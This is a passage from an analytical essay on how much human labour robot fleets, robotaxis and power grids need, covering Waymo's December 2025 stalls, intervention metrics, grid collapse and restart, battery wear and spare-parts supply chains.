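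Remote work per car will have to keep falling if Waymo is to grow without hiring many more agents. The company had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources quoted by Semafor. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. To manage with 70, Waymo would have to cut remote work per car by 85%.

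### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. The cars also sometimes sent agents a request for confirmation, a precaution from the early days of the service. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike and agents fell behind. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended the service, and its cars returned on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025).

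It is unclear why the agents fell so far behind. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the work would have totaled 58 hours, and 70 agents could have done it in 50 minutes. Perhaps the answers took much longer than usual, most of the requests arrived within a short time, or only some of the agents held the right certificate. Waymo hasn't published enough to tell. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

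The authority also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which would be half of the fleet that Waymo reported for six cities two months later. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* instead reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. This is probably more accurate, since one car can be counted several times.

People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's emergency workers moved at least two of the cars. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's telephone line for emergency services 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

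Some of the cars were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote system handles each car's request separately. Even if an agent answers a boxed-in car's request correctly, the car can't move until the one in front does.

*Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City & County of San Francisco, 2023) had already reported that cars from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo's, stopped unexpectedly in the city for minutes to hours. The city believed that eye contact, gestures and conversation on the spot worked much faster than calling a remote adviser.

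Two engineers who specialise in driverless car safety said Waymo should have foreseen the problem. "California loses power all the time," Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University recommended mock disaster drills with city officials, which resembles Bainbridge's advice on training for rare events.

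Waymo responded mainly with a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively and with fewer requests for help. It also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The update should prevent a repeat of this jam, but it would do less in an earthquake or a flood, when many cars would need help at once for other reasons.

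A disaster that also brought down the mobile network would cut the cars off from their agents. In Mass Transit's *Waymo announces huge expansion across Bay Area, but when will it start?*, Scott Moura, an engineer at the University of California, warns that a confused car without a connection could stall with no way to get it unstuck. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a place to pull over. Both could be right, because a car may be able to park safely on an open street but have nowhere to go in gridlock.

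### Dropped items and dead robots

Remote staff can do less to help warehouse robots, because these robots' exceptions more often involve an object in the wrong place. The fallen items and blocked lanes on Amazon's floors, described earlier, are typical. Robots that pick up individual goods have more ways to fail. They can grasp two items instead of one, drop one on the way, or jam a box that is already full. A remote operator who can steer the arm can sometimes put the extra item back, but can't reach one that has rolled under the conveyor.

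Grid-storage warehouses, such as those built by the Norwegian company AutoStore, are even less accessible. They stack bins of goods directly on top of each other beneath a metal grid, with no aisles between the stacks. Robots drive along the top of the grid and hoist the bins out. A robot that breaks down blocks the tracks it stands on and the bins below it. Software can send the other robots around it, but somebody still has to fetch it or tow it to the edge. The working robots have to keep clear while a person is on the grid, so recovering one robot can interrupt the work of many others. A bin that sticks in its shaft may cause the same trouble.

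### How researchers measure interventions

Most robot-learning research reports a success rate, the share of attempts that work when someone resets the scene before each one. Such a test can't show whether small errors accumulate when a robot repeats a job without a break. *Habilis-β* therefore proposes a continuous run, measured by completed tasks per hour and by *mean time between interventions* (MTBI), which is the length of the run divided by the number of times the robot needed outside help.

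Tommoro Robotics tested its model on a humanoid that took items from two bins and dropped them into boxes moving along a conveyor. In one hour the robot completed 124 cycles and needed help 26 times, or about every 137 seconds. A leading rival model, π0.5, completed 19 cycles with standard training and needed help every 46 seconds. Much of the advantage came from Tommoro's training data, which included long recordings of the task repeated without resets. When the company retrained π0.5 on this data, the rival completed 79 cycles and needed help every 95 seconds.

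A one-hour test is too short to measure the mean time between interventions (MTBI) precisely. With 26 interventions, the true MTBI could plausibly lie between about 95 and 210 seconds. Even an hour without interventions would show, with 95% confidence, only that the MTBI exceeds 20 minutes.

The intervention count also leaves out some of the manual work. The test began with full bins, and people refilled them when they were less than a tenth full and the robot had failed three times in a row. People also shuffled the contents by hand after five interventions in a row. Similarly, the fault count in the 96-robot training run left out the resets between attempts.

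MTBI can also fall when a robot becomes more productive. In simulation, training the Habilis model to move faster more than doubled its output, from about 250 to 573 tasks an hour, but cut its MTBI from 72 to 39 seconds. The faster robot made more attempts, so it had more chances to fail. I calculate from those figures that it completed about six tasks per intervention, compared with five for the slower one.

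For now, either number implies a lot of labour. A thousand robots at the humanoid's rate would need help 26,000 times an hour. If each intervention took a minute, about 440 people would be busy at any time, almost one for every two robots.

ARMADA measures how much less help robots need as they learn from earlier interventions. After each round of attempts, Yu and colleagues retrained the robots on what had happened, including the moments when a person took over. Over three rounds, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier method that needs constant human supervision. ARMADA started from a higher rate, so it had more room to improve. The test runs were again short, with 30 attempts per task in each round. In a separate trial with three robots folding towels, each round lasted 20 minutes.

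Even after retraining, the robots often misjudged which way a mug was turned or how deeply the gripper held it, and Yu and colleagues doubt that more human corrections alone would fix this. People also still had to reset the scene after a failure. The researchers call this a temporary solution and note that existing automatic reset methods work only for simple, reversible actions such as picking something up and putting it down.

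### Would better AI remove the exceptions?

Exceptions that need only judgement may well be a symptom of immature software. A remote agent's advice is only information, so a sufficiently capable AI system could give it instead, either in the car or in a data centre. It would also cope better with a surge, because a company can start a thousand copies of a program much faster than it can call in a thousand people. Waymo's update after the power cut moved one such decision from the agents to the cars.

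Many exceptions combine a decision with a physical job, and AI advice covers only the decision:

| Exception | What judgement can settle | What still takes hands |
|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic light | Whether to cross | Nothing |
| Obstacle in the lane | A path around it | Nothing, unless the car is boxed in |
| Spilled marbles | When to stop and start again | Gathering them up |
| Dead robot on a storage grid | A detour for the other robots | Fetching the robot |

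Better AI would also reduce the physical jobs, since a more skilful robot drops fewer things and has fewer collisions. But better AI can't prevent punctures or worn-out motors, and people will still leave objects in the way.

On one very unusual day in San Francisco, people retrieved cars by hand in at least 63 of nearly 1,600 long stoppages, or about one in 25. The share in normal service could be much lower.

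Even a small share of requests that need a visit matters, because a visit takes much longer than a remote answer. In the earlier example, 1,000 vehicles sent 500 requests an hour and kept about four people busy. If one request in 25 led to a visit, and each visit took an hour with travel, the fleet would need 20 visits an hour and keep 20 more people busy. An AI system that answered every question perfectly would replace the four people answering remotely but not the 20 making visits. On these assumptions, visits take more labour than remote answers once more than one request in 120 needs a visit.

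Without people to visit them, the cars in this example would run for an average of 50 hours each before an exception stopped them permanently. Even with flawless advice, half the fleet would be stranded after about 35 hours of driving. These estimates exclude the cleaning and charging that people do at the depots.

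## Charging, fuel and the power grid

Even a robot that has no faults and needs no advice stops when its battery is empty. Amazon's Proteus drives for about two hours between short charges, and warehouse robots with bigger batteries can last a whole shift. Humanoids typically run for two to four hours, partly because their motors use power even when they stand still. Delivery drones rarely fly for much more than half an hour because they need power just to stay in the air.

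Robotaxis last longest between charges. The electric Jaguars that Waymo has used for years have a rated range of roughly 240 miles, though the power drawn by their sensors and computers reduces it. Waymo's cars average about 190 miles a day each, according to its February figures, so a car needs roughly one full charge daily.

Many of these machines can find a charger by themselves, and some can swap their own batteries, as a later section describes, but the chargers need mains electricity. Without it, drones would stop within an hour, most warehouse robots and humanoids the same day, and robotaxis by about the next morning.

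### How batteries age

A lithium-ion battery loses a little capacity every time it charges and discharges. Side reactions inside the cells use up lithium that would otherwise carry charge, and these reactions speed up when the battery is hot, very full or charging fast. Manufacturers therefore rate a pack by how many full cycles it can deliver before its capacity falls to a set level, often 80% of the original. Two half-discharges count as one full cycle.

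A battery pack good for 2,000 full cycles lasts about five and a half years at one cycle a day and about 16 months at four. A robotaxi goes through close to one cycle a day. A humanoid that works for two hours and then charges for one, day and night, goes through eight and wears out its pack in 250 days, so a fleet of a thousand would need four new packs a day.

A robot can keep running on a worn battery pack. At 80% capacity, the humanoid with a two-hour battery runs for 96 minutes and has to charge more often, which ages the pack faster. Batteries also age while unused, so the robotaxi's pack may not last the full five and a half years. But a fleet cut off from new packs would still be able to work for months or years on its old ones.

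### Keeping supply equal to demand

The chargers depend on a grid that stores very little energy compared with what passes through it. Power stations must therefore generate almost exactly as much as customers are using, second by second. The big generators on a grid all turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. If demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the spinning machines, which slow down. The frequency then falls at the rate

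df/dt = −f0 · ΔP / (2 · H · S),

where f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and S is the combined rating of the connected generators. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that full rated power. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, cites a European recommendation of two seconds. With that much inertia, an isolated 50-hertz grid that suddenly lost a tenth of its generation would slow by 1.25 hertz per second. It would be down to 48 hertz, a dangerously low level, after 1.6 seconds.

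Nobody in a control room can react that fast, so automatic controls respond first. Governors at the power stations detect the falling frequency and open valves to let in more steam, gas or water. Under European rules, this first reserve must reach full output within 30 seconds. A central computer adjusts selected plants over the following minutes to bring the frequency back to normal. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off blocks of customers, a step known as load shedding. Other relays disconnect generators and lines before they are damaged.

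Voltage needs separate control. As the current alternates, lines and motors repeatedly take in energy and return it, a flow called *reactive power*. A lightly loaded line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage unless other equipment absorbs it. Generators can absorb it automatically, but operators also have manual methods, such as switching lines in or out, changing transformer settings and connecting *shunt reactors*, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists all three as manual actions.

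People also do the slower work of forecasting demand, deciding which plants should run (*dispatch*), taking lines out of service for repair, ordering fuel, and restarting the system after a collapse. Sometimes they have to ration electricity. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how a winter storm in February 2021 left Texas so short of power that customers had to be cut off to reduce demand.

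### The staff New York isolated

In March 2020, New York's grid operator, NYISO, had to decide which workers it most needed to protect from COVID-19. Its *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes how 37 volunteers lived in trailers at its two control centres for eight weeks: 31 grid operators, two managers, two people who looked after the buildings and two caterers. Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running* reports that seven were on duty at any one time, serving a state of nearly 20 million people.

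The isolated grid operators were hard to replace because the job takes months of training. In Greentech Media's *New York's Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*, Jon Sawyer, one of the isolated managers, describes software that presents tens of thousands of data points, updated every six seconds. Operators look for abnormal patterns and plan for whatever could go wrong next. California's grid operator also isolated critical staff, Power Magazine reported. PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, suggested in its *Best practices for control centers to limit the spread of the coronavirus* a separate "dirty" control room for operators who had tested positive but had no symptoms.

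Seven people can run a state's grid only because many others do the physical work. *COVID-19 and the Power Sector*, from IPPNY, an association of New York power producers, reports that NYISO also considered power-station staff crucial and would have supported exempting them from travel restrictions. Line crews, pipeline operators and train drivers also kept working outside the trailers. Software could probably take over much of what the seven did, since they mostly watched screens and gave instructions, but the people who received those instructions would be harder to replace.

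### Power stations without staff

Estimates of how long a power station would run unattended are informal. The most detailed is in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a column about 20 years old by SDStaff Una, who drew on months spent in control rooms and on conversations with plant operators. Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd, considered wind and solar power in a chapter about the last artificial light on an Earth without people, which a blog reproduced as *The last human light* (2021). The wind and solar figures in the table are from Munroe, and the others are from Una.

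| Plant | Time unattended | What is likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours for many plants | Empty bunkers or an unanswered alarm |
| Gas | 1–3 days | Falling pipeline pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A disturbance on the grid |
| Hydro | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |
| Wind | About three years | A worn gearbox |
| Solar | As long as the electronics last | Dust or a failed component |

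A coal plant can stop running even with months of fuel in its yard. American power plants held 102 million tons of coal in August 2026, according to the *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) from the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. Plants that burn bituminous coal, mostly in the east, had enough for 125 days. The EIA calculates such figures by dividing the stockpile by the expected rate of use, so they hold only if somebody moves the coal indoors. At most plants, bulldozers push it onto a conveyor that fills bunkers above the burners. Full bunkers hold enough coal for between 8 and a little over 24 hours, and Una says uneven feeding can reduce output after only two to four hours.

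Driverless bulldozers would give such a plant access to the rest of its coal. But in Una's experience, a critical alarm also goes off at coal plants every one to three hours on average, and some of these alarms need prompt action, for instance when the steam is too hot.

Gas power plants store little or no fuel on site. The experts Una consulted thought most pipelines would hold their pressure for one to three days without people, or less if the controls and other electrical equipment lost power. A blackout can therefore cut off the gas that power stations need to restore electricity. The turbines can run with very little attention. Una worked at a plant with simple gas turbines that ran for three days at a time while the operators did little more than turn the output down at night and up in the morning. Combined-cycle plants, which also use the exhaust heat to make steam, have more parts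 that can fail and might last only a day or two.

A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for 500 days or more, but it needs the grid to keep running. Its cooling pumps run on electricity, and if the grid's frequency drops too far, the pumps slow down and the protection system shuts down the reactor. US rules require a licensed operator at the controls of a running reactor, so an owner who lost the whole crew would have to shut it down. If everyone had gone, nobody would be left to order a shutdown, and the two nuclear operators Una asked expected an unattended reactor to run for days.

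Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and pumps have to carry that heat away. If the grid is down, diesel generators power the pumps, and American plants typically store about a week's diesel. Alan Weisman, who wrote *The World Without Us* (2007), expected every nuclear plant on Earth to fail or melt down within a year of humans disappearing, according to NPR's *Imagining a World Without Humans* (2007).

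Hydroelectric stations are probably the most durable of the large plants, because the reservoir stores weeks or months of water and the machinery needs few controls. Munroe gives a much longer estimate than Una, citing a Hoover Dam operator who told a television programme that the dam would run on autopilot for several years. That may be true of the Hoover Dam, which is very large and well kept and has an enormous reservoir, but a smaller station could stop much sooner if leaves and branches blocked its water intake.

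Munroe's figure for wind is the least convincing in the table. He says modern turbines are rated to run for 30,000 hours, or about three years, without servicing, but that rating doesn't measure how often they break down in the meantime. In surveys, working turbines typically have anywhere from about one failure a year to several. If each turbine had two failures a year that needed a visit, then by the exponential formula half of a wind farm would have stopped after about four months, and only one turbine in 400 would still be running after three years.

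Solar panels need no fuel and usually have no moving parts, so without human maintenance they could outlast other power sources. Dust would lower their output, though, and the inverters that convert their direct current into alternating current usually fail before the panels do.

All these times assume that the rest of the grid keeps working, but even a working power plant disconnects itself when the grid around it collapses.

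### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost their entire mainland grid on 28 April 2025, a mild spring day when every control room was staffed. Before the blackout, solar panels were supplying 20.1 of the roughly 36 gigawatts the two countries were generating, according to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry. The system had plenty of inertia and enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of two gigawatts, equivalent to the output of two nuclear reactors.

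The voltage had been fluctuating since about 10:30 a.m. Around noon, power began to swing back and forth between Spain and the rest of Europe. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by switching on extra lines and reducing the flow between the two countries, but this left the lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage.

Red Eléctrica also asked for more thermal power plants to help control the voltage. The quickest needed about 90 minutes to warm up and had started only minutes before the collapse, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). Operators had also disconnected some of their shunt reactors when the swings pulled the voltage down. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found that only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest by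 hand and ran out of time.

At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces a second after that. By then Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts, including smaller units. At 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. By 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the transformer disconnected, the grid had collapsed.

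Load shedding began automatically but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Engineers designed it for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The blackout is weak evidence that operators keep a grid running from minute to minute, since they were present and it failed anyway. Faster automatic voltage control might have done better. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says the technology for the recommended remedies is ready to deploy, and switching the shunt reactors automatically would remove one job that people were too slow to do. The events after the blackout are much stronger evidence that grids need people.

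### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to run the pumps, fans and controls that start them. A *black start*, which restores a grid after a blackout, begins with one of the few stations that don't, usually a hydroelectric one. Operators use it to energise a nearby line, then add customers and other power stations in small steps to keep supply and demand balanced. They build several of these separate networks, called islands, and match their frequencies before joining them.

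Spain could also draw on neighbouring grids that still had power. A line from France restored the first substation at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, according to Red Eléctrica. By 15:30 Spain had eight islands running, each a section of the grid operating separately, although some first attempts had failed, according to Power Peak Digest. Almost half of Spain's demand had returned by ten in the evening, according to Modern Power Systems, and Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of it by seven the next morning.

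Restoring power after the blackout took a lot of work at Spain's nuclear plants. *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026), by the Spanish nuclear regulator CSN, describes four running reactors that shut down automatically when the grid frequency fell. Emergency diesel generators started at every site, although one at the Trillo plant failed to start and another took over. Outside power took between 5 and 15 hours to return. Control-room staff often had to repeat the switching, because their procedures assumed that only part of the country would lose power. Trillo's outside power came back and failed four times before it stayed on.

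Andorra lost power for only seconds because an automatic system switched it to the French grid. This worked because Andorra is small and France still had power. No large grid is set up to restart without people after a total blackout, so if people withdrew everywhere, the first complete collapse of each grid would probably be permanent.

### How long the lights would stay on

Una expected scattered blackouts in North America within four to six hours of everyone's disappearance, an unstable system within 12 hours and darkness almost everywhere within 24. A few rural areas near hydroelectric stations might keep power longer. Munroe expects coal and oil plants to begin shutting down in the first few hours, but he doesn't say when whole grids would fail. The remaining plants would have to make up for the lost power, which is difficult even with people in charge, and the failures would spread.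 Dorn reports in *When the Last Light Source Would Go Out* that Munroe's later video reaches the same conclusion.

Weisman also said electricity would be among the first things to fail. In *An Earth Without People*, an interview with Mirsky, he said New York would flood within 48 hours, because workers pump 13 million gallons of water a day out of the subway even in dry weather. The power would have to fail earlier than that, since the 48 hours includes the time the tunnels take to fill.

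Weisman's reason, which is only partly right, is that nuclear and coal plants have fail-safe switches in case nobody is monitoring them. The Spanish reactors shut down because the grid's frequency was falling, even though their crews were at work, and Una expected an unattended reactor to outlast a coal plant by days. The switches would turn the first serious disturbance into a blackout, but they would not cause the disturbance.

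Una and Munroe both expect that cause to be a shortage of generation, starting with coal. Coal supplied about 51% of American electricity when Una wrote, and it now supplies less than a fifth. Gas has replaced much of it and should last somewhat longer, so an estimate of one day may be too short for the United States if fuel is the deciding factor.

An abandoned grid could also fail from high voltage, which neither of them considers. Demand would drop once factories and offices stopped, and voltage can spike when demand is low and generation stays online. When demand fell in the spring of 2020, NYISO's operators had to concentrate on holding the voltage down. High voltage also brought down the Iberian grid, where operators were likewise doing part of the voltage control by hand. A grid could fail this way even if every plant had plenty of fuel, perhaps on the first night of low demand.

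These two corrections point in opposite directions, and nobody has run the experiment. About a day still seems a reasonable central guess for a large grid, but a few hours or several days wouldn't be very surprising. Season and weather would matter a lot.

The estimates also assume that people vanish without warning. Una suggests that operators with time to prepare could split the grid into islands, cut off unneeded districts and disable alarms that shut plants down for minor reasons. Coal stocks might then last six months at reduced output, and reactors a year or more. But Una's scenario keeps some staff at work, and preparation would extend the power supply much less without them.

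### Why rooftop solar goes dark too

Solar panels with an ordinary inverter don't power the house during a power cut. The inverter times its current to match the grid's voltage, so when the grid fails it has no signal to match. Safety standards also require it to disconnect, typically within two seconds, because panels still feeding power into the street could electrocute a repair worker who believed the line was dead. They could also damage equipment if the grid came back out of step with the inverter.

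According to *2025-April-28*, a blog post from the Polytechnic University of Valencia, older Spanish rules treated small generators as secondary and favored disconnecting them in any incident. The rules did not require them to control voltage or frequency, or to help restart the grid after a blackout. ENTSO-E found that small units, such as solar panels on houses, disconnected as the voltage rose on the day of the blackout, which made matters worse.

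A solar site can run independently of the public grid if it has a switch to disconnect from it, a battery to cover nights and passing clouds, and a *grid-forming* inverter, which sets the voltage and frequency itself. The controls must reduce the solar output when the battery is full and turn off less important equipment when it runs low. The inverter must also be able to supply the surge of current when large motors start.

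Running a robot fleet on solar power does not take an extreme amount of equipment. Suppose a thousand warehouse robots use an average of 200 watts each, day and night. They need 4.8 megawatt-hours a day, which about one megawatt of panels can supply in a sunny place. To run for 16 hours without useful sunlight, they also need a battery of at least 3.2 megawatt-hours. Three consecutive dark days would require more than four times as much storage, unless the robots stopped. Lighting, cooling, conveyors and computers would increase these requirements. Most warehouses with solar roofs have neither the battery nor the grid-forming inverter they would need.

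### Servers and phone masts

A charged robot may still be useless if the computers that direct it have no power. Data centres have backup batteries that last a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Their tanks commonly hold enough fuel for one to three days. A data centre that draws 30 megawatts burns about 8,000 litres of diesel an hour, so a two-day supply is nearly 400,000 litres, or 11 road tankers. Even with unlimited fuel, the engines need fresh oil every few hundred hours, so somebody has to service them within about three weeks.

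A warehouse's own server room often has less protection. If it has batteries but no generator, the servers that steer the robots could shut down while the robots still had an hour or more of charge. The Wi-Fi access points need backup power as well.

Mobile networks are even weaker, because they depend on thousands of separate masts. A typical mast has batteries for a few hours, and only the more important sites have generators. During the Iberian blackout, internet traffic in the affected area fell to about 17% of its usual level. Inspectors at the Almaraz nuclear plant could not reach CSN's emergency room by telephone until 21:35, nine hours after the collapse. The nuclear plants still met their communication requirements, because they must plan for such failures.

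Robotaxis would lose contact with their remote agents when the mobile masts' batteries ran out. If those batteries last four hours, a car that was fully charged when the power failed could still have more than half its charge when it loses contact.

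## Spare parts and the supply chains behind them

A fleet with its own solar panels, batteries and servers would still shrink as parts broke or wore out. Specialist manufacturers make most of those parts, and the world depends heavily on one or two companies or a single country for a few of them. How long a fleet could last without deliveries depends on how many spares it holds and whether anyone can move working parts from one robot to another.

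### The parts and their makers

The most specialised mechanical parts in a robot arm are its reducers, the compact gearboxes in the joints. Large industrial arms mostly use *cycloidal* reducers, in which an off-centre shaft pushes a disc with rounded lobes around a ring of pins. The disc has one fewer lobe than the ring has pins, so a full turn of the shaft rotates the disc backwards by only one lobe. Many pins share the load, which helps the gear survive shocks.

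Humanoids and cobots (small arms that work next to people) more often have *strain-wave* reducers, which are lighter. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin toothed steel cup, pressing opposite sides of the cup into a rigid toothed ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor shifts the cup by two teeth, so the joint turns once for every hundred turns of the motor. Each turn of the motor also bends the cup slightly, and the steel can eventually crack from fatigue.

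The Japanese company Nabtesco claims more than 60% of the world market for industrial robot gears in its exhibitor profile for the trade fair "all about automation". messe.tv's *Nabtesco* instead reports that about 60% of industrial robots have these gears in their joints. Another Japanese company, Harmonic Drive Systems, leads the market for strain-wave gears. Its 50 years of know-how are hard for competitors to copy quickly, according to Envalith, a website with data from Japanese company filings. But Chinese manufacturers sell cheaper strain-wave gears, so a buyer who can redesign a joint has more choice than these market positions suggest.

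Order backlogs give a rough idea of how long customers wait for gears. At the end of March 2026, the Nabtesco division that makes them had 20.2 billion yen of unfilled orders and had sold 22.3 billion yen of goods in the previous three months, Envalith reports. At that rate, the division would need nearly 12 weeks to fill those orders. The ratio was almost the same a year earlier, so the typical wait doesn't seem to have grown even though sales rose 28%.

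The wait at Harmonic Drive Systems may be getting longer. Envalith reports that the company's order backlog grew 42.4% in a year, while sales of reducers in its Japanese segment rose 24.2%. Some of the new orders came from AI robot makers that are moving to mass production. Owners who need a spare gear are therefore competing with companies that want thousands of gears for new robots.

A robot also needs many parts that have more suppliers. The makers below are prominent examples:

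| Part | What goes wrong without a working one | Some leading makers |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings | The joint wobbles or seizes | SKF, Schaeffler, NSK |
| Encoders | The controller loses track of the joint | Heidenhain, Tamagawa Seiki |
| Magnet motors | The joint has no drive | Yaskawa, FANUC |
| Power electronics | The motor gets no controlled current | Infineon, Mitsubishi Electric |
| Processors | The robot has no control program running | Nvidia and Intel as designers, TSMC as manufacturer |
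| Battery cells | A mobile robot can't leave its charger | CATL, BYD |
| Specified lubricants | The gears wear out early | Kyodo Yushi, ExxonMobil |

A repair technician can't choose freely among all the companies that make a part. Dozens of companies make encoders, but many encoders send their readings in a format that only certain controllers accept. A bearing has to match the shaft to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Lubricants are easier to substitute, although the wrong grease can shorten a gear's life. Supply is most concentrated for the magnets inside the motors and for processors, because TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

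### China's controls on magnets

Motors in robot joints have to be small and strong, so most use permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium stops the magnets from weakening when the motor gets hot. Neodymium, dysprosium and terbium are *rare earths*, a group of 17 metals that are hard to separate from one another. China makes 92% of the world's rare-earth magnets, according to a 2023 Aspen Institute report cited by Fortune.

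In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Elon Musk told investors that the "magnet issue" had disrupted production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, within weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) reported that companies expected weeks of delays while exporters dealt with the new licences. Musk said Tesla's products could mostly do without such magnets. Optimus was an exception because the motors in its arms must fit into a small space without overheating.

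The licences affected new robots far more than existing ones. Magnets hardly wear out, so a running fleet needs new ones mainly when technicians replace a motor. They sometimes do this even when the magnets still work, because FANUC's remedy for a worn brake shoe is to replace the whole motor.

China widened its controls in October 2025. The new rules would have required even companies outside China to get permission to export products containing more than 0.1% controlled Chinese material, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. A month later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, China suspended these rules for a year, but the licences introduced in April remained compulsory.

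The October rules are still on hold in late November 2026, and China has extended the pause until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A separate Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which affects chips more than motors, is on hold until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A robot maker that orders magnets today can't be sure which rules will apply when the magnets are ready to ship.

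China's total exports of rare-earth magnets have recovered, reaching 5,126 tonnes in April 2026, 94.8% more than a year before, according to customs data in Soha's *Trung Quốc 'siết van' với Nhật Bản*. That increase overstates the recovery, because export licensing began in April 2025 and held back exports that month.

Japan, where FANUC, Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems are based, is having a harder time. Relations with China worsened in November 2025 after the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about defending Taiwan. From then until May 2026, China exported no dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*. News On Japan's *Rare Earth Squeeze Threatens Japan's Factories* reports that one Japanese magnet maker had received only a third of its order by mid-January,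 and that two weeks later deliveries had "almost stopped". According to an unnamed customer cited by Soha, the large magnet maker Shin-Etsu stopped taking new orders for magnets with dysprosium. Shin-Etsu declined to comment.

In the evidence published so far, companies report more worry than lost production. Nearly 200 Japanese company filings mentioned rare earths in May and June, and in more than two-thirds of them the company said export controls were hurting its business or might do so. Omron, which makes industrial robots and medical devices, said the effect on its output was not significant, according to a Reuters report that The Spokesman-Review republished. Omron doesn't buy rare earths itself, though some of its components contain them. But the car-parts maker Aisin has admitted that the controls affected its production.

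Takeshi Higashifukasawa, an economist at Mizuho Research Institute, warned that companies "cannot afford to be optimistic". Satoru Yoshida, a commodities analyst at Rakuten Securities, attributed the difference between industries to how much each had stockpiled before the squeeze. The Japanese government's policy is to hold about 60 days of reserves, and some companies hold more. Stockpiles can hide a shortage for months, so the lack of reported factory disruptions in the first half of 2026 is only weak evidence that Japan can do without Chinese supplies.

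### How many spares to keep

A spares store has to cover the failures that occur while new parts are on their way. If N robots each contain one part of a certain type, the part fails at a rate λ and a delivery takes a time L, the expected demand during one delivery is

D = N · λ · L.

Holding exactly D parts would leave the store short about half the time, because chance can produce more failures than expected. Random, independent failures follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and its standard deviation is the square root of the average. A planner who wants enough parts 95% of the time therefore needs roughly

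stock = D + 1.64 · √D.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots, each with a gearbox that lasts five years on average, and a new gearbox takes three months to arrive. The fleet will use an average of 200 gearboxes a year, or 50 during each three-month wait. Because the number of failures varies by chance, the planner needs about 12 more, for a total of about 62.

A small fleet needs a much larger margin of spares relative to its size. The owner of 20 robots can expect to need one gearbox while waiting for a delivery, but must stock three to be 95% sure of having enough. That figure comes from exact Poisson probabilities, because the square-root formula is too crude for such small numbers. Since larger fleets need a smaller margin relative to their size, manufacturers and large operators can keep spares more cheaply, and many small owners rely on the manufacturer's stock.

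Those 62 gearboxes include the ones on order. If the owner orders a replacement after each failure, about 50 are on order at any time and only about 12 are on the shelf. That is enough for normal business, but if the supplier stops all deliveries, including orders it has already accepted, the shelf will be empty in about three weeks.

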